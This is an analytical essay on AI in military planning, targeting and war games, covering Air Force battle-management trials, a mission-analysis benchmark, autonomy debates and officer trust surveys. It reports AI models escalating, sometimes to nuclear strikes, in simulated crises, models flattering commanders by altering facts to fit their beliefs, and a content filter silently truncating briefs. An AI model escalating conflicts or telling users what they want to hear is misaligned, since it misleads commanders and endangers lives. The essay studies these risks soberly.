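Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No officer can read 300 options for every target, so a program has to select the few she sees, and in doing so it makes most of the choice. If it sorts by speed, she may never see a slower option that would have spared a tanker crew a dangerous flight. A commander who wants AI to draft plans but not choose them therefore has to ask how many drafts there were and how the software shortened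 the list.

In the third trial, in September 2025, seven teams tested tools on problems that combined air, sea, space and electronic warfare, such as protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were "viable and tactically valid." People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

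In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the trial, gave several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people forgot under stress but the best software retained. The company behind the winning tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the briefing so that its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

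The comparison also sets the best tool against human performance in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The trial also did little to show whether the software had stopped making the mistake General Claude described, because the simulation could not fully represent weather and organisers had to introduce it by hand as events such as airfield closures and delays. Still, a gap of 97 to 48 is large, and it would be surprising if unfamiliar problems and tidy data explained all of it.

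Writing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an executable plan. If software did every step with 97 percent reliability, its errors were independent and nobody corrected them, about two plans in three would come out right:

0.97¹³ ≈ 67 percent

A follow-on trial in May 2026 began to link the steps. Its tools identified objects, matched them with weapons or other means, and wrote courses of action. One captain said his team used to take 50 minutes to an hour on one tasking and could now do five or six. This is one officer's impression, and Ohlund said his team was still analysing the data (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Another DASH ended in September 2026 with a Space Force officer in charge of the crew, but *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) gives no figures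 for speed or accuracy.

General Claude has two reasons for keeping a person in the process. The first is that someone must check whether the plans work, which matters less as the software gets better. The second, which he gives in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, is that even with a lot of automation there must be "a human to decide this is the right thing to do". This second reason would still apply however accurate the software became. Rainey's "disastrous mistake" could rest on either reason.

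Checking AI's work also gets harder as the task gets larger. Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's battle network programmes, wants to keep AI's tasks narrow for now, so that operators still have a good idea of what the result should look like. An experienced officer can see that a missile is wrong for the weather, but has much less basis for judging a hundred-page campaign plan.

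### What the drafts leave out

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 current language models on a task closer to the operational level: mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out what the problem is before proposing courses of action. For each of ten fictional crises, the models received ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence reports and legal annexes, and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Military planners had prepared a list of 1,257 pass-or-fail items covering what the briefs should contain and which mistakes they should avoid.

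The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the briefs included 58 percent of the required points that a document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that the models had to infer. The models did worst when they had to look ahead, including 31 percent of the points about what the commander would need to find out before deciding. Giving them more time to reason did not reliably help.

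About six failures in ten were omissions. One brief mentioned "willing regional partners" where the documents named seven governments. The phrase is accurate, so a commander who reads only the brief has no reason to question it, but her staff cannot plan flights without knowing which countries they would cross. She would notice the omission only if she knew the documents herself, and then the brief would have saved her much less time. The models also presented uncertain reports as facts, which led to the hidden assumption about the depots. In the section on known facts, they made 44 percent of the mistakes that the planners had listed in advance.

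No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so the score of 62 percent does not mean that the models did worse than people. A planning team would need a week or more to write each brief. A language model did the grading. When four trained planners graded a sample of the same items, its grades agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with one another, which was only moderately well. The planners split two against two on 26 of 190 items, so some of the models' failures are on points where competent officers disagree.

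A content filter also cut off all of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs on one crisis and four out of five on another, mid-sentence and without explanation. No human staff would fail this way, and a headquarters that relied on the model would have had to write those briefs itself.

### Language models in war games

A war game tests how a plan fares against an opponent who reacts. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment, now dated, in which five language models played the leaders of eight nations. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons.

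*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared models with human experts in the same war game. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in their individual actions and strategic tendencies. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome. This is a serious weakness for a staff that wants to rehearse against a particular enemy general, because the models would play a cautious opponent and a reckless one in much the same way.

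*Managing Escalation* also describes a later comparison of seven models on 400 diplomatic and military scenarios, which found large differences between them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A headquarters that changed its software supplier could start receiving more aggressive drafts even though nobody had chosen a more aggressive policy.

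In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play national leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. The options ranged from complete surrender to nuclear war. No model chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even when losing badly, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They did launch full strategic nuclear attacks, but rarely.

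The models also behaved very differently under a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as passive in open-ended crises but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. The percentages are rough because there were so few games, but the change is large enough to matter to a commander who includes a deadline in her request.

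Wording had a similar effect in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland. All eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more often when the prompt framed the dispute as coercion. The study uses a loose measure of escalation that counts harsh rhetoric along with military moves, and a person might also respond more firmly to coercion. Even so, staff can take the simple precaution of requesting the plan several times with different wording and checking whether the recommendation changes.

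Researchers don't yet know whether current models are more aggressive than current officers. The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and Payne's games had no human players. People might also have escalated in a game that gave points for winning and put no real city at risk. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests models' military decisions against checklists written by three experts in military law. A checklist can show whether a model has identified a legal limit, but the commander still has to judge how close to that limit to go.

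### Mission command and who interprets the order

Suppose the commander orders her forces to stop the missiles by Friday so that transport flights can resume. On Wednesday an artillery captain loses radio contact and sees launchers reloading at a depot that is not in the plan. Under mission command he can attack without asking, because he knows her goal. If he also knows that the transports will need the bridge next to the depot, he may hold his fire.

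This works only if the commander trusts her subordinate's judgment and he understands her purpose well enough to apply it to a case she never mentioned. Officers build that understanding by training and, to a large extent, planning together. When a staff argues for an hour about whether to bomb the depots, everyone in the room learns what the commander cares about. If software delivers ten finished plans and she picks the fourth, they learn only which one she picked, and she may not be able to explain her choice much better than they could.

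This argument is a reason for commanders to help draft plans as well as choose them. It goes further than Rainey's position and is harder to reconcile with a tool that produces plans in eight seconds. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH, described a possible compromise. She said some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and that her team built on them. Staff may still learn what their commander wants by arguing over the remaining 20 percent.

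The plans in *COA-GPT* were close to the opposite of mission command. Every unit received a precise command and followed it until the battle ended, whatever happened around it. Units in a computer game have no initiative, so the higher losses are weak evidence about real soldiers. But Goecks and Waytowich attribute the losses to nobody being able to adjust once the fighting had started, and armies give their captains discretion so that they can adjust.

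Software might eventually also interpret orders in the captain's place. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes agents, which are programs built on language models that turn an instruction or a statement of intent into a list of tasks and work until they reach the goal. Subordinates do something similar under mission command. But the low *MA-Bench* scores for inferred judgments suggest that current models would often miss what an order implies without stating, such as the need to leave the bridge standing.

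Supporters of AI reply that it would give subordinates more freedom. A battery commander has no large planning staff and now has to wait for headquarters, but with a good tool he could draft a plan and compare alternatives in minutes. If Rainey is right about how much available information commanders lack, the captain at the depot would act more wisely with a map that shows the bridge and the transport schedule. At the symposium Lacdan covered, Major General Denise McPhail, who runs the US Army's network command, said that AI "empowers commanders" but that critical thinking must remain with people.

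The opposite worry is that AI will tempt superiors to interfere. The software that shows the captain the whole battlefield can also show the general what his battery is doing. In the past, the general often learned what the captain had done only afterward, so she had little choice but to trust him. If she can redraw the whole plan in seconds, she can also redraw his part of it. After a few such corrections, a sensible captain will start waiting for the general's changes before he acts.

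Ohlund's account of the May 2026 trial suggests another way decisions could move up to senior officers. He wants computers to consider every combination of air, space and cyber action, but an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation. In Ohlund's view, the battle manager's job is to "package the options for the general". As more plans combine several kinds of force, a junior officer can approve fewer of them alone, even if he has the tool that wrote them.

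Both effects could occur in the same army, depending on who gets the tools and who can change whose orders. The published DASH results cover the speed, number and validity of plans, but not how often junior officers acted on their own. A future trial could measure this by giving two headquarters the same software but letting the general see and change the captains' plans in only one. Halfway through, the organisers could cut the radio links and see which captains still act.

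## Why senior officers keep the decision to use force

At a conference in Tampa on 19 May 2026, a moderator suggested to Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, that AI for finding targets might be a "holy grail" for his troops. Bradley answered that whoever threw the first stone from a sling needed confidence that it would hit what he aimed at, and that anyone who uses AI to deliver violence needs the same confidence. He said there will "always be a human in the loop". *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’* (White and Schogol, 2026) also reports his claim that the command does not let computers order or carry out lethal actions.

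Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) gives more of his reasoning. He said that whoever decides to use lethal force must be able to trust that the force will stay within the laws of war, and that machines "can't be held accountable". He added that no algorithm perfectly models a "black swan", an event too unusual for anyone to have prepared for. He also said that very few systems on today's battlefields, if any, run "true AI at the edge", meaning on the weapon or sensor itself, so to some extent he was refusing machines a power that hardly any of them could yet use.

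*As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bradley also said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, provided people are confident that it will strike only where they intend. This is the agency's paraphrase, and he may have meant only that software would propose targets for a person to approve. If he meant that AI would choose targets without that approval, his objection would last only until testing gave people enough confidence, which is hard to reconcile with "always".

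Retired officers differ more widely. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the important question is whether AI supports the targeting cycle or controls it. He asks whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". That is the official American standard. It is looser than Bradley's, because a commander who switches on an automatic air defence system for an hour may have used appropriate judgment even though nobody approves each shot. AI can also easily go from supporting the targeting cycle to controlling it without anyone noticing. Software that ranks targets supports the cycle, but if officers stop changing the ranking, the software comes close to controlling the cycle.

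David Petraeus, a retired general and former director of the CIA, predicts that by 2030 armies will begin to use command networks that collect data from autonomous sensors and direct weapons with little or no human involvement. He also expects "agentic AI staff officers", programs that do staff work without rest. This is mainly a forecast, but TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) also reports that he wants military institutions to change to make use of such systems.

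Serving officers have to reassure troops and voters, and they answer to Hegseth, who wants AI adopted quickly. Retired officers can speak more freely but may not know what the newest systems do. All of these officers are American, and allied commanders may set different limits on AI's role.

### Someone has to answer for the strike

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio calls suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised his men to fire, but they shot at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls immediately telling his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

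The laws of war define much of that responsibility. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and they may not attack if the harm they expect to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. An army can question, retrain or try a platoon leader who breaks these rules, which gives him a reason to be careful, but none of these measures works on a drone. Matthew North argues in a 2025 thesis, summarised in Air University's *Ethical, Legal and Operational Challenges of AI-Driven Warfare and Autonomous Systems*, that a deep learning model cannot explain its output, so investigators cannot find out from the model why the weapon fired.

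White and Schogol trace the idea to a 1979 IBM manual, which concluded that a computer "must never make a management decision" because nobody can hold it accountable. Companies have largely ignored this advice. Banks let software turn down loan applications, and if it does so unlawfully, the bank is responsible.

Armies could do the same. Suppose the commander at the air base sends ten armed drones to search a valley for launchers for an hour, and one of them destroys a timber lorry and kills its driver. Machines can't be accountable any more than artillery shells can, but she chose the weapon, the valley and the hour, so she can answer for the death much as she would if she had shelled the valley.

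She can answer for shells more easily, though, because she knows roughly where they will land. If the drone passed every test and then attacked the lorry for a reason that no engineer can find, punishing her seems arbitrary, but excusing her leaves nobody to answer for the driver's death and gives the next commander nothing to do differently. Her responsibility means little unless she can foresee what the drones will do, which may be why Bradley speaks of accountability and confidence together.

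If a duty officer had only ten seconds to look at a blurred picture, investigators could later identify him as the person responsible for a mistake, but he would have had little chance of preventing it. The argument from responsibility is a good reason to give the decision to someone with enough time and information to make it, but it does not show that a person must decide on every shot separately.

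### Confidence and the limits of testing

Bradley's comparison with the sling overlooks that an autonomous drone can not only miss, as a stone can, but also pick a different target. Someone who releases the drone therefore needs confidence in its choice of target as well as its aim, and that choice is much harder to test.

Bradley says that his command tests its AI tools before using them. Suppose testers want to be 95 percent sure that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle less than once in 1,000 attacks. They need about 3,000 trials in a row without a single mistake, because a drone that went wrong exactly once in 1,000 times would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

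0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

Even at that error rate, a force that attacked 5,500 targets, as Cooper's had by 11 March, could expect to hit five or six wrong ones.

The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble the war. An enemy who works out what the drones look for will move his launchers into sheds and drape netting over lorries. Three thousand successful trials in open country then give the commander very little reason for confidence.

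Frequent updates also make autonomous systems harder to test. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he wants to develop, test and modify autonomous systems as fast as war changes. He cites Ukraine, and he is probably right that a drone soon stops being useful without updates. But every update makes the drone slightly different from the one that passed the trials, so testers must repeat many of the trials or show that the change could not have affected how the drone chooses targets.

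Hegseth also wants to test these systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat. Combat is the most realistic test, but people may die from the errors it reveals.

Soldiers don't go through 3,000 trials either. They go into battle after months of training, and surprises confuse them too. Bradley's remark about black swans counts against machines only if people usually cope better with situations that nobody foresaw. This is plausible, but he gave no evidence for it. A clearer difference is that soldiers tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a thousand drones with the same software may all mistake the same kind of lorry for a launcher at once.

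### What a soldier would notice

Ramos objects to autonomous weapons mainly because they miss context. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Someone at a window may be hanging out laundry or getting ready to shoot. Soldiers judge intentions from behaviour and surroundings, he argues, whereas software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are few things they could misidentify. But he thinks AI "structurally cannot" replace people in close combat on the ground.

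That claim is stronger than his examples support. A weapon does not need to understand what a broom is if it reliably does not shoot people who carry one. Experiments can test whether software is that reliable, and the results may change as models improve. Analysts did better than Maven in the tests Manson reported in 2024, but those tests covered only object recognition, which is easier than judging a person's intent.

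Ramos's own story could also support the case for autonomy, because it shows that humans shoot the wrong people too. He had air support, radios, elite troops and several reports that agreed, but he still gave the wrong order. He writes that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He concludes that AI should inform such a decision but a person should make it. Someone who favours autonomy could ask why an officer twenty hours into a battle should be free to overrule the software if it had found a contradiction.

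One possible answer is to let software stop a shot but not fire one. A system that blocked Ramos's order until he had checked again might have protected the two Rangers without choosing a target. A veto can also be dangerous, because if the movement on the ridge had been the enemy, the delay could have led to deaths in his platoon.

Better recognition will not settle every question of context. White and Schogol cite a Los Angeles Times report about a 62-year-old man in Lebanon whom Israel tracked with AI-powered targeting systems. He had once fought for Hezbollah but had an administrative role rebuilding a village when a drone killed him outside his family home. The software apparently identified the intended man, but whether he was still a lawful target depended on what his role involved, which is a matter of law and judgment. Human operators oversaw the strike, but their presence does not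 show how carefully they considered it.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel who pressed his superiors to investigate a deadly 2019 American air strike in Syria, compares modern systems to land mines. He told Task & Purpose that a mine, once in place, cannot tell friend from foe and is hard to control or recall. He says modern systems are far more sophisticated but present some of the same difficulties.

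Suppose the ten drones enter the valley at two o'clock, and at ten past two an allied patrol takes shelter there. The commander can order the drones home only if the radio link works. She could not recall a shell at all, but a shell lands within a minute or two, while the drones could find the patrol at any time in the next fifty minutes. A weapon that can search for longer is more useful against launchers that move, but it also leaves more time for something to change after its release.

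Jamming makes this harder to fix. War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the US directive on such weapons, argues that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. It adds that the directive does not require a person in the loop, so Bradley's promise goes further than American policy. But jamming that prevents a pilot from approving an attack also prevents a commander from cancelling it, so she is least able to correct a mistake in the conditions where autonomy is most valuable.

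She can set limits before launch instead. The drones could attack only inside a marked area and only for twenty minutes, and then would fly home. This gives her more of the control she has over a shell, but the drones would miss launchers that appear later or on the next road.

She often needs less autonomy than this. The Ukrainian add-on finishes an attack after the link fails, so the pilot can pick the target before the jamming starts. This does not work if nobody can see the target while the link still holds, as with a launcher hidden far behind the front. Jamming is therefore a strong argument for using autonomy against that launcher, but a fairly weak one for using it against a tank the pilot has already seen.

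### When there is no time to ask

Suppose twenty missiles come over hills 25 kilometres from an air base, flying at 250 metres per second. They will arrive in 100 seconds. An officer who had to approve each interception would have less than five seconds per missile, because the interceptors also need time to reach their targets. Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes that crews can use against such an attack.

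"Always" is therefore too strong for American forces in general, although Bradley was speaking about special operations. Senior officers seem comfortable with the exception. Deptula points out that the US military has long used automation in its weapons. Some objections to autonomy are also weaker here. Little other than a missile approaches at that height and speed, so context matters less. The crew can switch the mode off, and the officer who switched it on can answer for doing so. Even so, crews of both systems have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft by mistake.

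The exception may be hard to limit. A swarm of small drones thirty seconds from the runway leaves as little time as the missiles do. An enemy rocket battery that is about to fire may leave only a few minutes, and a commander could describe an automatic attack on it as defence too. But the battery may be next to a school, and then the objections about context apply again in full. A rule based only on the time available would let the machine fire anyway, so a better rule would also take into account what else is near the target.

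### Whether adversaries will wait

Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy commander of Army Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that the United States is not using AI to replace people but that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to. If he is right, an army that waits for human approval could lose to one that does not. As an example, he said that adversaries were developing a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-enabled sensor detects movement. The article gives no evidence for this claim. The weapon he described is also close to a land mine with a better sensor, and an army could use one even if its generals made every important decision themselves.

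Chinese military writing makes it possible to check part of his claim. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations in Japan, searched more than 145,000 articles that the *PLA Daily* published between January 2018 and June 2026. The paper is the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. In War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim describes its consistent message that machines may sort data and draft options but that final authority and responsibility belong to a human commander. Rainey could have written much of this. Lim found that the number of articles with this message more than tripled, but the paper's coverage of AI was growing quickly as well:

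| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| About AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| The second group for every 100 of the first | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.3-fold |

Most of the increase therefore comes from the paper writing more about AI. Articles that link AI to command also roughly tripled, so the share of them containing the message rose only slightly. Still, the message did not become less common as enthusiasm for AI grew. Lim may have miscounted some articles because he searched for phrases such as "the commander decides" rather than classifying the articles by hand.

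Chinese specialists have expressed similar doubts. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* found that many of them worried about untrustworthy AI killing civilians, attacking friendly forces, or starting and escalating wars. The study used 59 journal articles by PLA officers, researchers and engineers, published from 2020 to 2022, before the language models that armies now use. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* adds that their fears included nuclear escalation. More recently, Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the *PLA Daily* warned of a "severe threat" from AI models that alter facts to match what their users already believe. Such a model could reinforce a commander's belief that the launchers reload at two depots, even if the evidence showed otherwise.

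Other Chinese officers want more automation. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA army's engineering university, wrote in China's leading military journal that algorithms should create optimal plans and AI should automate decisions in real time, according to the Ukrainian news report *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026). The report does not specify which decisions he meant, and they could range from assigning radio frequencies to ordering strikes. A second article in the same journal, by scholars from his university and another, proposed that people and machines decide together, with AI helping commanders process information and develop plans.

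China's leaders want the technology. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping told the PLA in July 2026 to "strengthen the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies". Xi may also have a motive that American generals lack. Lim argues that he does not fully trust his army's competence and hopes that machines will compensate for it. Of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, only one remains, and he has never commanded troops in the field. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens) discusses AI-enabled command as a possible way to bypass disloyal officers. Nouwens expects it to raise the risk of escalation, because it would be harder to understand how the PLA reached its decisions and what data it had used.

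Distrust could also make an AI system's plans unreliable. *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*, a summary of Lim's essay by the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН, reports his warning that officers who fear punishment may exaggerate how ready their units are. The system would then plan with forces that do not exist, and its output would make the false reports look verified.

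Coffman is right that China is pushing hard for military AI. Chinese military writing does not support his claim that the aim is to replace commanders, but an official newspaper is much better evidence of what the leadership wants officers to believe than of which weapons China's engineers are building. It is also not evidence about Russia, North Korea or Iran. China is suspicious of the American use of military AI too. The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms* reports that Chinese defence spokesman Jiang Bin accused the United States of weakening human accountability by giving algorithms a growing role in combat decisions. He could now cite Petraeus's forecast and Hegseth's new command in support.

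Even a real race would not automatically favour removing people. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, believes that the first country to fully harness AI responsibly will gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he was thinking of sensing, analysis, planning, logistics, and command and control, and he said that AI would not replace people for key decisions. If the staff has spent 72 hours preparing an air strike, removing the officer who needs two minutes to approve it saves almost no time. Coffman's worry is much more serious when two swarms of drones are fighting each other, because a two-minute delay may then decide the battle.

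### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this a valuable first step that leaves much work to do. Strategic Command, which oversees the American nuclear arsenal, takes the same position on human control. General Anthony Cotton, its commander before Correll, said that AI could help nuclear command systems but that a person must stay in the loop (Breaking Defense, *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems*).

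The objections to autonomy are strongest for nuclear weapons. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Developers also can't test the software against real cases, because no country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles and every warning of such an attack has been false. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a Cold War incident in which a flock of geese was mistaken for a Soviet nuclear attack. A model trained on the historical record would have many false alarms to learn from but no real attack, so its developers would have to simulate one and hope the simulation was accurate.

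Speed is also a weaker argument for automation than it first appears. A president may have only minutes before incoming missiles land, but the United States does not have to fire before it knows whether the warning is real, because it keeps armed submarines hidden at sea that can retaliate after an attack.

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, points out that a country could keep people in the launch decision and still use AI for anything from processing early-warning data to autonomous targeting. The New Republic is most concerned about "left of launch" operations, which try to predict an enemy launch and disable the weapons beforehand. It bases its argument on contracts, government documents and commanders' statements. Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon currently gives AI in nuclear operations a low priority.

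Suppose software wrongly predicts that an enemy will launch nuclear missiles within the hour, and the president orders a conventional strike on the launchers. The strike would be consistent with what Washington and Beijing agreed, because a person made the decision and the United States used no nuclear weapons. But the enemy would have to decide whether the bombs falling on its nuclear forces were the start of a larger attack.

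## What surveys of officers show about trust and autonomy

Senior commanders usually hold their posts for only a few years, so their position on AI will last only if the officers who succeed them share it. Many of them first attend a war college, where experienced officers study strategy. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who now teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed students there and at the Naval War College about how much they would trust hypothetical military systems.

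Lushenko (2026) found in *AI, trust, and the war room* that these students trusted fully autonomous systems less than systems that left people some control. The difference was modest, and other features mattered at least as much. The students seem to share the generals' preference for human control, but probably not Admiral Bradley's insistence that people "always" have it.

### Nine features picked at random

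If a survey asks officers only whether they trust autonomous weapons, one officer may picture a missile defence system on a ship while another pictures a drone hunting people in a town. Their answers will differ even if they would agree about both weapons. Lushenko avoided this problem with a conjoint experiment, in which people rate whole descriptions whose details vary at random.

Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. A list then described nine features of the technology: whether it worked on the ground, in the air or in space, what it was for, how precise it was, how much control people kept over it, how many civilians it killed, how many soldiers it saved, how much it contributed to the mission, what rules governed it, and which other country had it. The officer rated the technology from 1 (strong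 distrust) to 5 (strong trust), then rated eight more.

One list might describe a ground-based strike system with maximum precision and some human control that killed 20 to 22 civilians, and another a fully autonomous aircraft that gathered intelligence and killed at most two. A computer picked each feature at random, so the autonomous systems were, on average, about as precise and as deadly as the supervised ones. If officers still rated the autonomous systems lower, the reason was almost certainly their autonomy.

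Random selection also produced some odd technologies, such as a communications relay that killed 200 civilians. Lushenko argues that these combinations resemble the uncertainty of real military planning, but planners are rarely unsure whether a relay will cause deaths on that scale. The officers still seem to have answered with some care, since 87 percent of their answers agreed when they saw the same description at the start and end of the survey.

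Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, with the midpoint at .5. Each average below covers every description with that feature, whatever its other eight features were:

| Feature of the system | Average trust, 0 to 1 | The same average on the original 1 to 5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | .70 | 3.8 |
| Mixed control, with some left to people | .68 | 3.7 |
| International rules | .67 | 3.7 |
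| US rules | .66 | 3.6 |
| Substantial precision | .62 | 3.5 |
| Full autonomy | .59 | 3.4 |
| Moderate precision | .59 | 3.4 |
| Highest level of civilian deaths | .47 | 2.9 |

Officers rated mixed control .09 higher on average than full autonomy, or a little more than a third of a point on the original scale. The 95 percent confidence intervals, .65 to .71 for mixed control and .56 to .62 for full autonomy, do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Officers also gave lower ratings to systems that people operated manually. They gave the highest ratings to systems in which AI does part of the work and a person keeps some control, which is roughly what Cooper, Rainey and Bradley say they want.

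"Some control" is a looser condition than Bradley's, though, because a person who is only on the loop has some control too.

### Lower trust is not a refusal

The officers preferred human control, but both averages for autonomy are above the midpoint, so they leaned slightly towards trusting even the fully autonomous systems.

However, whether the average for full autonomy falls above or below the midpoint depends partly on which systems the survey described. Some killed almost nobody and others killed a great many people. If Lushenko had included more of the deadly ones, the average would have been lower, perhaps below .5, without any officer changing his mind. The gap between the two averages is more informative because both come from the same mix of descriptions.

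An average can also hide disagreement. A score of .59 could mean that nearly everyone was lukewarm, or that 59 percent of ratings were strong trust and 41 percent were strong distrust, which would leave a large minority close to refusing AI. The officers' written comments suggest that they did disagree. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," though he added that AI was a big part of the future. Another wanted accuracy above 95 percent for strike systems with no human to hold accountable.

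The first officer would presumably keep a person in charge whatever the tests showed, while the second seems willing to hand a strike over to the system once it is good enough. Bradley has said things that fit either view. The second officer's standard is also lower than it sounds, because an error rate of 5 percent would have meant 275 wrong targets among Cooper's first 5,500.

The averages suggest that precision can make up for a loss of human control. Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by .11, slightly more than full autonomy lowered it. If the effects add up, officers would trust a very precise autonomous system about as much as a less precise one that people partly control. Precision looks less likely to make up for lost control in strikes. Officers trusted AI less for strikes than for gathering intelligence, and combining strikes with full autonomy lowered trust by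 .12.

Civilian deaths had a much larger effect than the degree of autonomy. A system with the highest level of civilian deaths scored .31 lower than one that killed at most two civilians, more than three times the gap between full autonomy and mixed control. One officer said he would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

The size of an effect in this kind of experiment depends on how far the researcher varies the feature. The civilian toll ranged from almost nobody to what one officer described as 1,000 to 2,000 people, and the step from mixed control to full autonomy is hard to put on a comparable scale. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that officers care three times as much about civilians as about human control.

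The survey may also understate how much officers value human control, because officers read how many people each system had killed, which a commander doesn't yet know when sending out drones. An officer who reads that an autonomous system killed at most two people has much less reason to want someone to supervise it.

Regulation affected officers' trust about as much as autonomy did. International regulation raised trust by .09 or .10 compared with no regulation. Systems under US rules scored .66 and those under international rules .67, a difference that could easily be chance, though Lushenko stresses the word "international". The officers seem to have wanted rules without caring much who made them.

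Whether China or Russia had the same technology made no measurable difference to officers' trust in it. This might have surprised Coffman, the retired general who warned that adversaries aim to replace people with AI, but China having an autonomous drone is no reason to expect the American one to work. An officer could distrust a weapon and still want the military to buy it because the enemy has one.

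### One hundred officers and an Army technology

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier article about the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer gave nine ratings, for a total of more than 800. That is enough to estimate what these officers thought, but Lushenko warns that they are a convenience sample, meaning people he was able to reach, and do not represent the US military or even its Army and Navy.

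The 2024 article and the 2026 paper are one piece of evidence because they draw on the same hundred officers. The officers answered in October 2023, before the war with Iran and before most of today's language models were released.

The two publications describe the survey's subject differently. In 2024 Lushenko wrote about trust in machines "on the battlefield". The 2026 paper is about strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war or how to end one. But the officers had read about a technology that Army forces use in an ongoing war, and the description specified a platform, a level of precision and a number of people killed. That sounds like a weapon or field equipment. An officer who trusts a precise drone might not trust a program that advises the president on whether to accept a ceasefire, and precision would mean something different for such a program.

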